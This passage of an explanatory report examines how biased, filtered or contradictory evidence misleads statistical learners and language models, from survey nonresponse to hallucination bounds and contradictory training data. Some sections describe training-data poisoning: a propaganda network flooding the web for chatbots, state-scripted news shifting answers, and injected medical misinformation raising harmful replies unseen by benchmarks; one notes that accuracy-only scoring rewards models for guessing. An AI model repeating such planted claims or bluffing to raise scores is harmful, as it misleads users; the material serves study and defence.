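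A dishonest researcher could try to get around the bound by collecting data only until the evidence favors a preferred hypothesis. Saint-Mont (2018), in *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests*, cites a 1970 result by Robbins that limits how often this can work. Even if the researcher checks after every observation and never gives up, the probability that the evidence ever favors a false hypothesis by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$.

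But the researcher has to name the false hypothesis in advance. Someone who can keep collecting data forever, and choose the hypothesis after each look, is certain to find one that the data favour over the truth by any given factor, even if it differs from the truth only minutely. Blume and Choi show that ordinary limits on a study remove most of this danger. They consider a 500-person trial of a useless treatment, in which the researchers check the data after each participant beyond the first 50 and stop if the data favour any degree of benefit over none by a factor of 20. The researchers would wrongly find a benefit only 5.6% of the time, despite looking at the data up to 450 times.

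### What the guarantees take for granted

In both proofs, $P(x \mid H)$ is how probable the learner thinks $x$ is under $H$, and also how often $x$ occurs when $H$ is true. This requires that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, and that the learner knows what process produced the data. If the data come from some third distribution, neither proof shows which hypothesis they will favour.

Physicists take this possibility seriously. In *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics*, Demortier and Lyons (2014) discuss experiments that compare the standard model of particle physics with a theory that adds a new particle. An unexpected signal might come from some other new physics, or from a bias in the experiment that nobody modeled. They therefore describe a "double test" that checks each hypothesis separately and can reject both. The test is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the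 data look improbable under every hypothesis on the list, and wrong assumptions about the data can also produce a perfect fit.

### The coin and the reporter

Someone tosses a fair coin many times where the learner can't see. A reporter tells the learner about every head but only half of the tails, chosen at random. The learner doesn't know how many tosses there were and assumes the reporter mentions every one. Half of the tosses are heads and a quarter are tails that the reporter mentions, so two thirds of the reports are heads.

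Every report is true, but each one adds on average 0.057 nats of evidence in favour of a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time over a fair one. The typical likelihood ratio is about 290 to one after 100 reports and about $4 \times 10^{24}$ to one after 1,000. With an honest reporter and a fair coin, the chance of a ratio of 8 or more for the biased coin can never exceed 12.5%. With this reporter, it is over 99% after 300 reports. The learner becomes practically certain that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time, and no test of fit will detect the error, because the reports look exactly like tosses of such a coin.

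LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, defines *filtered evidence* as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and adds that it can still be useful with care. A learner who knew the reporter's habits could correct for them. If the coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, the expected share of heads among the reports is $2\theta/(1+\theta)$. Setting this equal to 2/3 gives the correct answer, $\theta = 1/2$.

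A learner who merely suspects the reporter is in a worse position. Many combinations of coin and reporter predict the same reports:

| Coin's chance of heads | Tails the reporter passes on | Heads among the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | all | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | one half | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | one quarter | 2/3 |
| 1/11 | one twentieth | 2/3 |

"Biased coin, honest reporter" and "fair coin, filtered report" give every possible sequence of reports the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them is always exactly 1. If the learner starts out thinking that the first is nine times as probable as the second, it will still think so after a billion reports. Statisticians say that the hypotheses aren't *identifiable* from this data. The learner's list of hypotheses includes the truth this time, but more evidence can favour the truth over a rival only if the two also predict different data.

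The learner could settle the matter quickly by watching the tosses directly. Seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses would favor the fair coin over the biased one by about 360 to one. Knowing the total number of tosses would also help, because receiving only 750 reports from 1,000 tosses would show that the reporter was leaving some out.

### Where a misspecified learner ends up

A learner is *misspecified* if none of its hypotheses describes the process that produced its data. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to investigate what happens to such a learner's posterior as the data grow without limit. He showed in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the data, or on several hypotheses if they tie.

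This again follows from the law of large numbers. As Zhang explains, the average log-probability that a hypothesis gives to the data settles at a fixed value, and the hypothesis with the highest value eventually dominates the others. That hypothesis is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth. If the truth is on the list, its divergence is zero, so it eventually dominates. Otherwise, the hypothesis that predicts the data best dominates.

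A wrong answer can predict the data better than the right one. Suppose the learner still trusts the reporter but considers only two possibilities, that the coin is fair and that it lands heads 75% of the time. The reports are two thirds heads, which is a divergence of 0.057 from the fair coin and 0.017 from the biased one. After 1,000 reports, the evidence typically favors the biased coin by about $10^{17}$ to one. The coin is actually fair, but the learner rejects that answer because it wrongly trusts the reporter.

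When two false hypotheses are equally far from the truth, more evidence can make a learner nearly certain of one and later of the other. Suppose an honest reporter describes tosses of a fair coin to a learner who considers only a 25% and a 75% chance of heads. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail triples the odds in favour of 25%. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around 80, so the learner will usually give odds of something like $10^{38}$ to one for one of the hypotheses. If the tosses continue, it will sooner or later become just as certain of the other.

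Misspecification is often harmless, however. If a coin lands heads 65% of the time and the learner considers only 50% and 70%, it will settle on 70%. That figure is false, but it correctly implies that the coin favors heads. Nearly all statistical models are wrong in some detail, and they would be useless if every such error mattered.

Later work has extended and qualified Berk's result. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* covers much richer sets of hypotheses and describes how fast the posterior concentrates. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that the usual conditions aren't always enough for the posterior to concentrate near the closest distribution. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) considers learners whose actions affect what they observe. The closest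 hypothesis can then change as their behavior changes, so there may be no fixed hypothesis for the posterior to concentrate on.

The same paper cites a related 1982 result by Halbert White for methods that pick the best-fitting hypothesis instead of updating a posterior. Pretraining a language model resembles these methods, because the cross-entropy loss equals the model's divergence from the distribution of the text plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. More text should therefore make the model match the source of the text more closely, including the source's errors.

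### How far off is a large sample?

The items that reach a data set often differ from those that don't, and the reporter's omissions are an extreme case of this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error this difference causes in an average.

Let $G$ be the quantity of interest, such as 1 for a head and 0 for a tail, and let $R$ be 1 for an item in the sample and 0 for any other. The population has $N$ items and the sample contains $n$ of them, a fraction $f = n/N$. The sample average of $G$ minus its population average equals the covariance of $R$ and $G$ divided by $f$. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

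$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \rho_{R,G} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

The first term, $\rho_{R,G}$, is the correlation between an item's value and whether it is in the sample. Meng calls it the *data defect correlation*, and it measures the quality of the data. The second term measures the quantity of data and falls to zero when the sample includes the whole population. The third, $\sigma_G$, is the standard deviation of $G$ in the population. It measures the difficulty of the problem, because the average of something that hardly varies is easy to estimate.

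The formula gives the right error for the coin. If the population is 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the 750 reports give $f = 0.75$, so $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ is 0.577. The correlation is also 0.577, and $\sigma_G$ is 0.5. The product is 0.577 × 0.577 × 0.5, or 0.167, which is the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

In a simple random sample, the correlation is typically only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size. For the roughly 231.6 million Americans who could vote in 2016, that is less than 0.0001. If people decide for themselves whether to respond, the correlation need not be this small, and Meng shows that the error is then $\sqrt{N-1}\,\rho_{R,G}$ times the standard error of a random sample of the same size.

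To see how much this matters, he used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey from 2016. Because the election results were known, he could calculate the correlation for each state from the answers of 35,829 respondents whom records confirmed as voters. The correlations for Hillary Clinton's support centered around zero. Those for Donald Trump's were almost all negative and centered near −0.005, so Trump's voters were slightly less likely to respond.

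Meng then applied this figure to all the polls of the campaign combined. He roughly guessed that they covered up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With a correlation of −0.005 and an evenly split electorate, the formula gives an error of 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. An analyst who treated the responses as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 points. The estimate from 2.3 million responses is only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

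A small difference in response rates is enough to produce a gap of this size, such as 0.95% among Trump's supporters and 1.05% among everyone else. If both rates doubled, to 1.9% and 2.1%, the poll would be twice as large, but its composition and its error of 2.5 points would stay the same. Its reported margin of error would still shrink further. Meng calls this growing confidence in an equally wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

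The combined poll is hypothetical, but the state results support his account. If a constant correlation causes the errors, their size relative to the standard error of a random sample should grow with the square root of a state's electorate. On a logarithmic scale, that means a slope of 0.5. The slope was 0.44 for Trump's vote (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton's (standard error 0.16), and Clinton's is compatible with no such bias.

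A larger sample still has some advantage. Meng compares administrative records that cover 80% of the population with a survey of 1% of the population that has a 60% response rate. The records give the better estimate unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. But nobody can calculate this correlation from the sample alone, because the sample includes only people who responded. The formula also assumes that the recorded values are correct. It accounts for tails that the reporter leaves out, but not for tails that he reports as heads.

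### Surveys of vaccine uptake

Outside elections, researchers can seldom compare a survey with the true figure. Covid vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues used this count in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, published in *Nature* in 2021, to check three online surveys of how many adults had received a first dose. The errors in May 2021 were as follows, with a range that allows for the official count being off by 5%:

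| Survey | Typical sample | Error (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 | 14 to 20 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 | 1 to 7 |

The smallest survey's confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Census survey's intervals missed it in almost every wave, and the Facebook survey's were too narrow to see on a graph. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave a less accurate estimate than a simple random sample of 10 people would typically give.

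The large surveys did badly because of how they found people, not because they were large. The Facebook survey invited active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau contacted households for which it had an email address or mobile number. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. The Facebook survey also had too many college graduates and white respondents, and didn't correct for either. The missing corrections can't fully explain the errors, since the Census survey made both and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship may have contributed.

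The errors in the large surveys also made comparisons unreliable, both over time and between states. These errors were a few percentage points in January and then grew, which distorted the trend. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of the states had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, although this rose to 0.78 by May.

Researchers have found similar errors elsewhere. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two Indian surveys, one with a median sample of 25,000 and the other with 2,700. The larger survey's average error was 37%, and the smaller one's was 14%. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found that 29 differed significantly from the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59, and that 24 of those were too high. Combining the surveys would have left much of the error in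 place, just as a vote among raters can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

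## How does the text that models are trained on misrepresent the world?

Like the large vaccine surveys, a training corpus is enormous but not a random sample. What people don't write down follows a pattern, just as Meng found that nonresponse to polls does.

### What people bother to write down

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes of death in the United States with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths in 2023 but received 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people, the ratio was over 18,000. The three outlets differ in their politics but divided their coverage among the causes in almost the same way, so adding more newspapers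 to a training corpus probably wouldn't correct the imbalance.

Each of these articles can be accurate about who died in a particular shooting, for example, even though together they are poor evidence of how common a cause of death is. In *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, Gwern argues, without measuring the effect, that the problem grows with the number of people reporters can write about. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening to a person in a given month happens about eight times a month among 8 billion people, so the news could consist entirely of accurately described flukes. A model can still learn the right figures if its corpus also includes other text, such as mortality tables.

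Writers tend to leave out the obvious and report the unusual, which researchers call *reporting bias*. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two examples from earlier work by Gordon and Van Durme. Writers seldom mention that grass is green, because readers already know it, and news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), the surplus of unusual events in text makes it harder for a model to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

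Researchers can test how well text reflects the world by asking people what color things are. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared people's answers with the colors that texts mention. By most measures, the texts matched the answers less closely for objects with one typical color than for objects with several, so text was less informative about the more obvious colors. But models don't have to copy the frequencies in text. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) notes that small models had repeatedly exaggerated this bias in what texts report, and concludes that very large ones could overcome some of it. The large models it covers, such as GPT-3, are small by today's standards. Training on images as well as text also helps models learn facts like these.

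Scientific papers also have a reporting bias, because researchers and journals prefer positive results. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* cites a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, they published 3 as negative and 5 as positive. A reader of the journals would therefore have counted 42 positive trials and 3 negative ones, instead of 38 and 24.

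The same paper works out what this does to a community that trusts what it reads. In one of its examples, a test of a false claim comes out positive 5% of the time, and a test of a true claim 60% of the time. Each published positive then multiplies the odds of the claim by 12, and each published negative multiplies them by 0.42. If every result appears in print, belief in a false claim soon collapses. But suppose negative results appear at 13% of the rate of positive ones, roughly as in the antidepressant trials. Then 29% of the published tests of a false claim are positive, and the average publication raises the log odds of the claim by

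$$0.29 \ln 12 + 0.71 \ln 0.42 \approx +0.10$$

so further research makes the community surer of the falsehood. (This calculation doesn't show that antidepressants don't work, since a true claim would also gain support.) Below a publication rate of about 15%, the average is positive. The paper puts the safe level for this example at 20% or more. True claims nearly always win acceptance in the model, and false ones win it much less often if negative results become easier to publish once a claim is well established. The paper thinks that this happens to some extent already.

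### Misconceptions that many people share

Some falsehoods are common in text because many people believe them, such as that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of questions that measures how often models repeat such beliefs, which it calls *imitative falsehoods*. The large models of the time were much less truthful on it than people were. *TruthfulQA* also predicted that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem. That is plausible for models that only predict text. A larger model can infer from indirect evidence that grass is green, but when most writers repeat a myth, the model lowers its loss by repeating it too.

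However, developers no longer rely on text prediction alone. Kalai and colleagues say that later training has reduced some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This improvement might not extend to specialized fields. The questions in *TruthfulQA* need no expert knowledge, and the paper warns that a high score doesn't imply truthfulness in a specialized domain. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a model could score well today partly because it saw them in training.

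### Who writes the most

English dominates most training corpora. In a language with less text, one prolific institution can supply a noticeable part of the training text about a subject. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that share long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

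Such text changes what a model writes. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model whose original corpus contained little Chinese, on additional documents. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

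Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues compared answers to the same questions in two languages. When they asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics, human judges found the answer in Chinese more favorable to the government than the one in English 75% of the time, compared with about 50% of the time for questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favorable to the government where the press was less free.

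These models are old, but Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, has repeated the main tests on current ones. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English, and across 38 countries, lower press freedom was associated with more favorable answers (a correlation of −0.89).

All of these figures measure how favorable an answer is, not how false it is. Chinese text written without state influence might also be more favorable to China than English text is. Waight and colleagues concede that the results of each of their studies could have other explanations, and they base their conclusion on the studies taken together. The mechanism they describe also doesn't require falsehood or bad intent. A smaller test on national vaccine schedules suggests that public health agencies influence models in a similar way, which is presumably good.

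### Floods and gaps

Some publishers may be writing for models on purpose. The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counts 150 sites, and reports that they collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce nothing original. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* argues that the network may exist partly to make chatbots repeat its claims. The researchers who wrote it coined the term "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) for this practice.

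The first figures came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to infoDOCKET's summary (2025) of the Axios article, the chatbots repeated the false story in 34% of their answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no real response in 18%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much lower rate from tests in April 2025. The researchers repeatedly gave four chatbots the same 13 prompts, and only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The worst chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 13.5% of the time. Only 34 answers cited a Pravda site, and 4 of those used it to support a falsehood. The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, for choosing obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for not separating answers that repeated a false claim from answers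 that flagged it as disinformation.

Almost all the citations came from prompts about details that mainstream outlets had never covered. The researchers call such topics *data voids* and blame them, rather than deliberate grooming, for most of the problem. But the two explanations are compatible, because someone who floods the web with a false story is most likely to succeed where nobody else has written about the subject.

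Neither audit gives a reliable rate for ordinary use. The samples of 15 stories and 13 prompts were small, and the researchers picked them because they expected trouble. Repeating each prompt 32 times doesn't enlarge the sample of prompts. The four chatbots in the later study could also search the web, so its results don't separate what the models learned in training from what they looked up.

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the misinformation made up 0.001% of the data and that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the problem. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million tokens,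 far more than a few bad web pages. Ordinary patients' questions might provoke fewer harmful answers than the prompts in the experiment, which were designed to provoke them.

### Text that models wrote

Models' own output also ends up in training data. Developers add some of it deliberately, such as the synthetic text that Anthropic lists among the training data for Claude Opus 5, and web crawls presumably pick up more without any label. If that output contains errors, the next model can learn them as facts.

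When models train on the output of earlier models, how much errors build up depends on how much other text remains in the corpus. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a newly pretrained model gets 20% of its birthday statements wrong, and that its output makes up a quarter of the birthday statements in the next corpus, with the rest being correct human text. Then 5% of the birthday statements in that corpus are false. If the next model copies those errors and also gets 20% of the remainder wrong, its error rate is 24%. If the same proportions hold in later rounds, the rate levels off at 25%. With no human text, it would rise from 20% to 36% to 49% and approach 100%. Checking the output before publishing it would lower these rates, because fewer errors would return to the training data.

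Recycled stories can mislead even when no model has made anything up. Gwern points out that people copy stories, perhaps with a language model's help, and remove the signs of where they came from, so readers think there were dozens of alarming incidents when there was only one. A model trained on those copies could make the same mistake.

### Why the truth often wins anyway

Because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, a model can learn the right answer even when most of the text is wrong. Suppose 60% of the mentions of someone's birthday in a corpus are false, but the false dates are spread evenly over the other 364 days. The true date then gets 40% of the mentions and each false date gets about 0.16%, so a model that has learned these frequencies and gives its most probable answer will be right.

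Models' made-up answers often differ from one another like this too. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (the Production Guild of Great Britain is one answer) and got three unrelated made-up answers. The protection fails when the errors share a source, such as a popular misconception, a scripted article or a story that hundreds of sites have copied.

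Developers can weaken some of these shared sources by filtering. Removing duplicates from corpora should reduce the weight of a copied falsehood, and Kalai and Vempala (2023) mention in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that considerable effort goes into it. Blocking unreliable websites can miss most of the material it is meant to remove, since only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated news came from known government or news domains.

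Checking content can work better where a trustworthy reference exists. Alber and colleagues compared their models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between, for example, drugs and diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this caught 92% of the harmful answers, and that 81% of the answers it flagged were harmful. But the method screened the models' answers rather than their training text, and few subjects have a database this good.

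### False answers from a corpus without falsehoods

Even if filtering removed every falsehood from its corpus, a model would still make errors about one-off facts such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala proved the first version of this result, and a simple count explains the error rate.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 true birthday statements, 200 of which are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source relates to the corpus in nearly the same way as the removed statement relates to the other 999, so about 20% of new statements will be about birthdays that the corpus doesn't contain. Alan Turing developed this reasoning, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate.

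If a model imitates the source closely, about 200 of every 1,000 statements it produces will therefore be about birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess these dates, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so about 199 of the 200 will be false. Around 20% of the model's statements are wrong even though the corpus contained no errors.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

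$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples that give the only answer to their question, $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and $N$ is the number of training examples. The term $\delta$ measures *miscalibration*: how far the model and its source differ in the total probability they give to the answers that the model considers likely. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down. With $s$ at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, the formula gives these minimum error rates:

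| Birthday examples in the corpus | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

If 20% of the facts in the training data appear only once, a model should err at least about 20% of the time. This rule is approximate, but it becomes quite accurate for large corpora. The minimum can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues show that with 100 million examples, some calibrated model would err at most about 20.1% of the time.

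The theorem holds only if there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's original bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is too large relative to the number of possible statements missing from it. Their argument also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear repeatedly, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Yet language models have often invented books and articles, even though most real titles appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store what it has read.

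The theorem also doesn't make false answers inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would imitate its training text very poorly, so its $\delta$ would be large. Later training can push a model in that direction, and GPT-4 became less calibrated when OpenAI trained it further.

Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2026 article that the usual tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. A test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, even though it got over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer some questions.

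They propose stating the scoring rule in each question, and tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. When declining earned 75% of a point, fewer than three quarters of the answers each model chose to give were correct, so all four would have scored higher by never answering. They also had each model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. With the rule stated, this raised all four models' scores, probably because a model that is guessing seldom makes the same guess twice.

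## What does a model learn when its training data contradict each other?

Filtering removes only some of the falsehoods in a corpus, and many of the rest contradict true statements elsewhere in it. A model often learns whichever claim appears more frequently, but the true and false claims might be equally common, and factors other than frequency might also affect which one it learns.

In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The two don't differ in style or source. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x correctly simplifies to 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random slips, such as a miscalculation that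 gives 2x + 11. In another, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule. If that rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer comes out as 2x + 5.

A *coherent falsehood* is a set of false statements that come from one consistent rule or source. The Philadelphia mistake is an example, unlike made-up birthdays, which are scattered over many dates.

### Measuring a preference for the right answer

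The usual test shows a model the correct solution and one wrong solution, and counts how often the correct one gets the higher probability. This *pair accuracy* overstates the preference for truth when errors can take several forms. Suppose half the solutions in the corpus are correct, and the other half are split evenly and unpredictably among ten errors. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. Its pair accuracy is 100%, although it gives wrong solutions as much total probability as the correct one.

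Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have written:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

In the example the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. It would be 50% with any number of possible errors, because the pieces of the wrong half always add back up to a half. So 50% is the null value, the score of a model that has learned the mathematics but has no preference between right and wrong. The results were as follows, where the last column covers only problems whose correct and wrong solutions are equally long:

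| Parameters | Pair accuracy, scattered errors | Share, scattered errors | Share, coherent falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favors the correct answer over scattered errors by 9 points, compared with the 37 points expected from pair accuracy. A second corpus, with a different generator, gave 59.4% at the same model size.

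The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they prefer falsehoods. When Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus with no wrong solutions, the largest assigned 99.7% of the probability to the correct answer, but the smallest only 64.1%. Small models spread probability over answers that never appeared in their training data, which could hide a weak preference for the truth. In the second corpus, the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters.

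Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over a coherent falsehood. Each problem here has only one wrong answer, so probability isn't split among several wrong answers and the ordinary comparison is fair. Over all problems the shares were slightly lower, from 43.5% to 48.8%, because the wrong solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings get more probability. Krestnikov found the same thing with Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had replaced names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of the comparisons.

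### Errors that a model can predict

A model can work out both the correct answer to a problem and the answer that a consistent false rule gives, but it can't work out a random slip. This suggests that what a model learns from contradictory data depends on whether it can predict the errors. Krestnikov tested this idea in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

In the key experiment, the wrong solutions add one of ten fixed amounts to a product. In the easiest version, the amount depends on the last digit of one number in the problem. In harder versions, it depends on the sum of the last digits of two or three numbers. Krestnikov tested the models on problems they had not seen. In every condition except the single false rule, Krestnikov scored the correct answer against the same kind of list, with about 17.5 wrong answers per problem.

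| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By a rule the models failed to learn | 53.2% to 56.1% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 47.6% to 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 48.6% to 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| By one false rule for all problems of a type | 49.3% to 50.7% |

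(The versions with two and three digits cover only the two smallest of these models.)

So the correct answer's advantage disappears when the model can learn which error to expect. The models in the one-digit version still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer that the rule selects. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer got about 65% of the probability that the two shared. Together, these figures imply that roughly 43% went to the correct answer, 24% to the selected wrong answer and a third to the other wrong answers on the list. The model might have moved toward the false system, or it might just have spread its probability more evenly across the answers. Krestnikov can't tell which, because he kept only the ratios and deleted the trained models. The corpora with random and learnable errors also contained different problems.

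### What Krestnikov withdrew, and one exception

The first version of the preprint made a stronger claim, based on the idea that training compresses data. A false system that takes more information to describe should be harder to compress, so a model should reject it more firmly. Two experiments seemed to support this. When the corpus used two false rules instead of one, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79%. But Krestnikov later measured the share on the same models, and it was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. Pair accuracy had risen because the wrong answers split their probability.

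The other experiment used a single false rule that required the model to store between 1 and 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's score against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the number of constants grew. Against all possible wrong answers, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that models reject complicated falsehoods more strongly, that coherent errors do better than the truth, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. Compression remains his motivation for the work, but he no longer presents it as a mechanism he has measured.

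The same experiment contains an exception to the main finding. Its simplest false rule, with one constant, is coherent, yet the correct answer scored 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but he notes that the rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct. One guess is that the wrong solutions in this corpus also contain correct arithmetic, so the true rule is more common overall than the false one.

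Coherent falsehoods may do worse when other facts have to agree with them. When Krestnikov added steps that checked a result with a different kind of mathematics, the correct answer won 60% to 71% of comparisons against a coherent false rule. He measured only pair accuracy here, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### When the falsehood is more common

A model shows no preference for the truth when a coherent falsehood is equally common in its training data, and it prefers the falsehood when the falsehood is more common. When 40% of the solutions were correct and 60% followed the false rule, Krestnikov's smallest model favored the false answer in 72% of pairs. When 20% were correct, it did so in 90%. These figures don't show that the model exaggerated the split in its training data, since a model that reproduced a 40/60 split perfectly would give the false answer the higher probability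 in every pair.

Scattered errors are much less dangerous even when they are in the majority. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four different errors for each correct solution:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from frequency alone | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

With four errors, each wrong answer gets at most 16% of the probability on average, so the correct answer is usually still the most probable. This splitting makes pair accuracy a bad measure of preference, but it helps anyone who uses the model's top answer. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions, those trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a coherent falsehood.

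These models are all tiny by current standards, and nearly all the evidence comes from artificial mathematics. Krestnikov trained only two models per condition above a billion parameters, each on less than half of its corpus. The design of the network may matter too, since an older design with 413 million parameters barely favored truth over scattered errors (51.2%), while a newer one of about the same size clearly favored it (56.8%). He makes no claims about commercial models. Still, the finding about coherent falsehoods held in nearly every setting he tried, and it fits the common observation that models repeat popular myths.

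### Clues about reliability

Krestnikov deliberately made his correct and wrong solutions look alike. Ordinary text often contains clues to which of two claims is more reliable, and models seem to pick up some of them.

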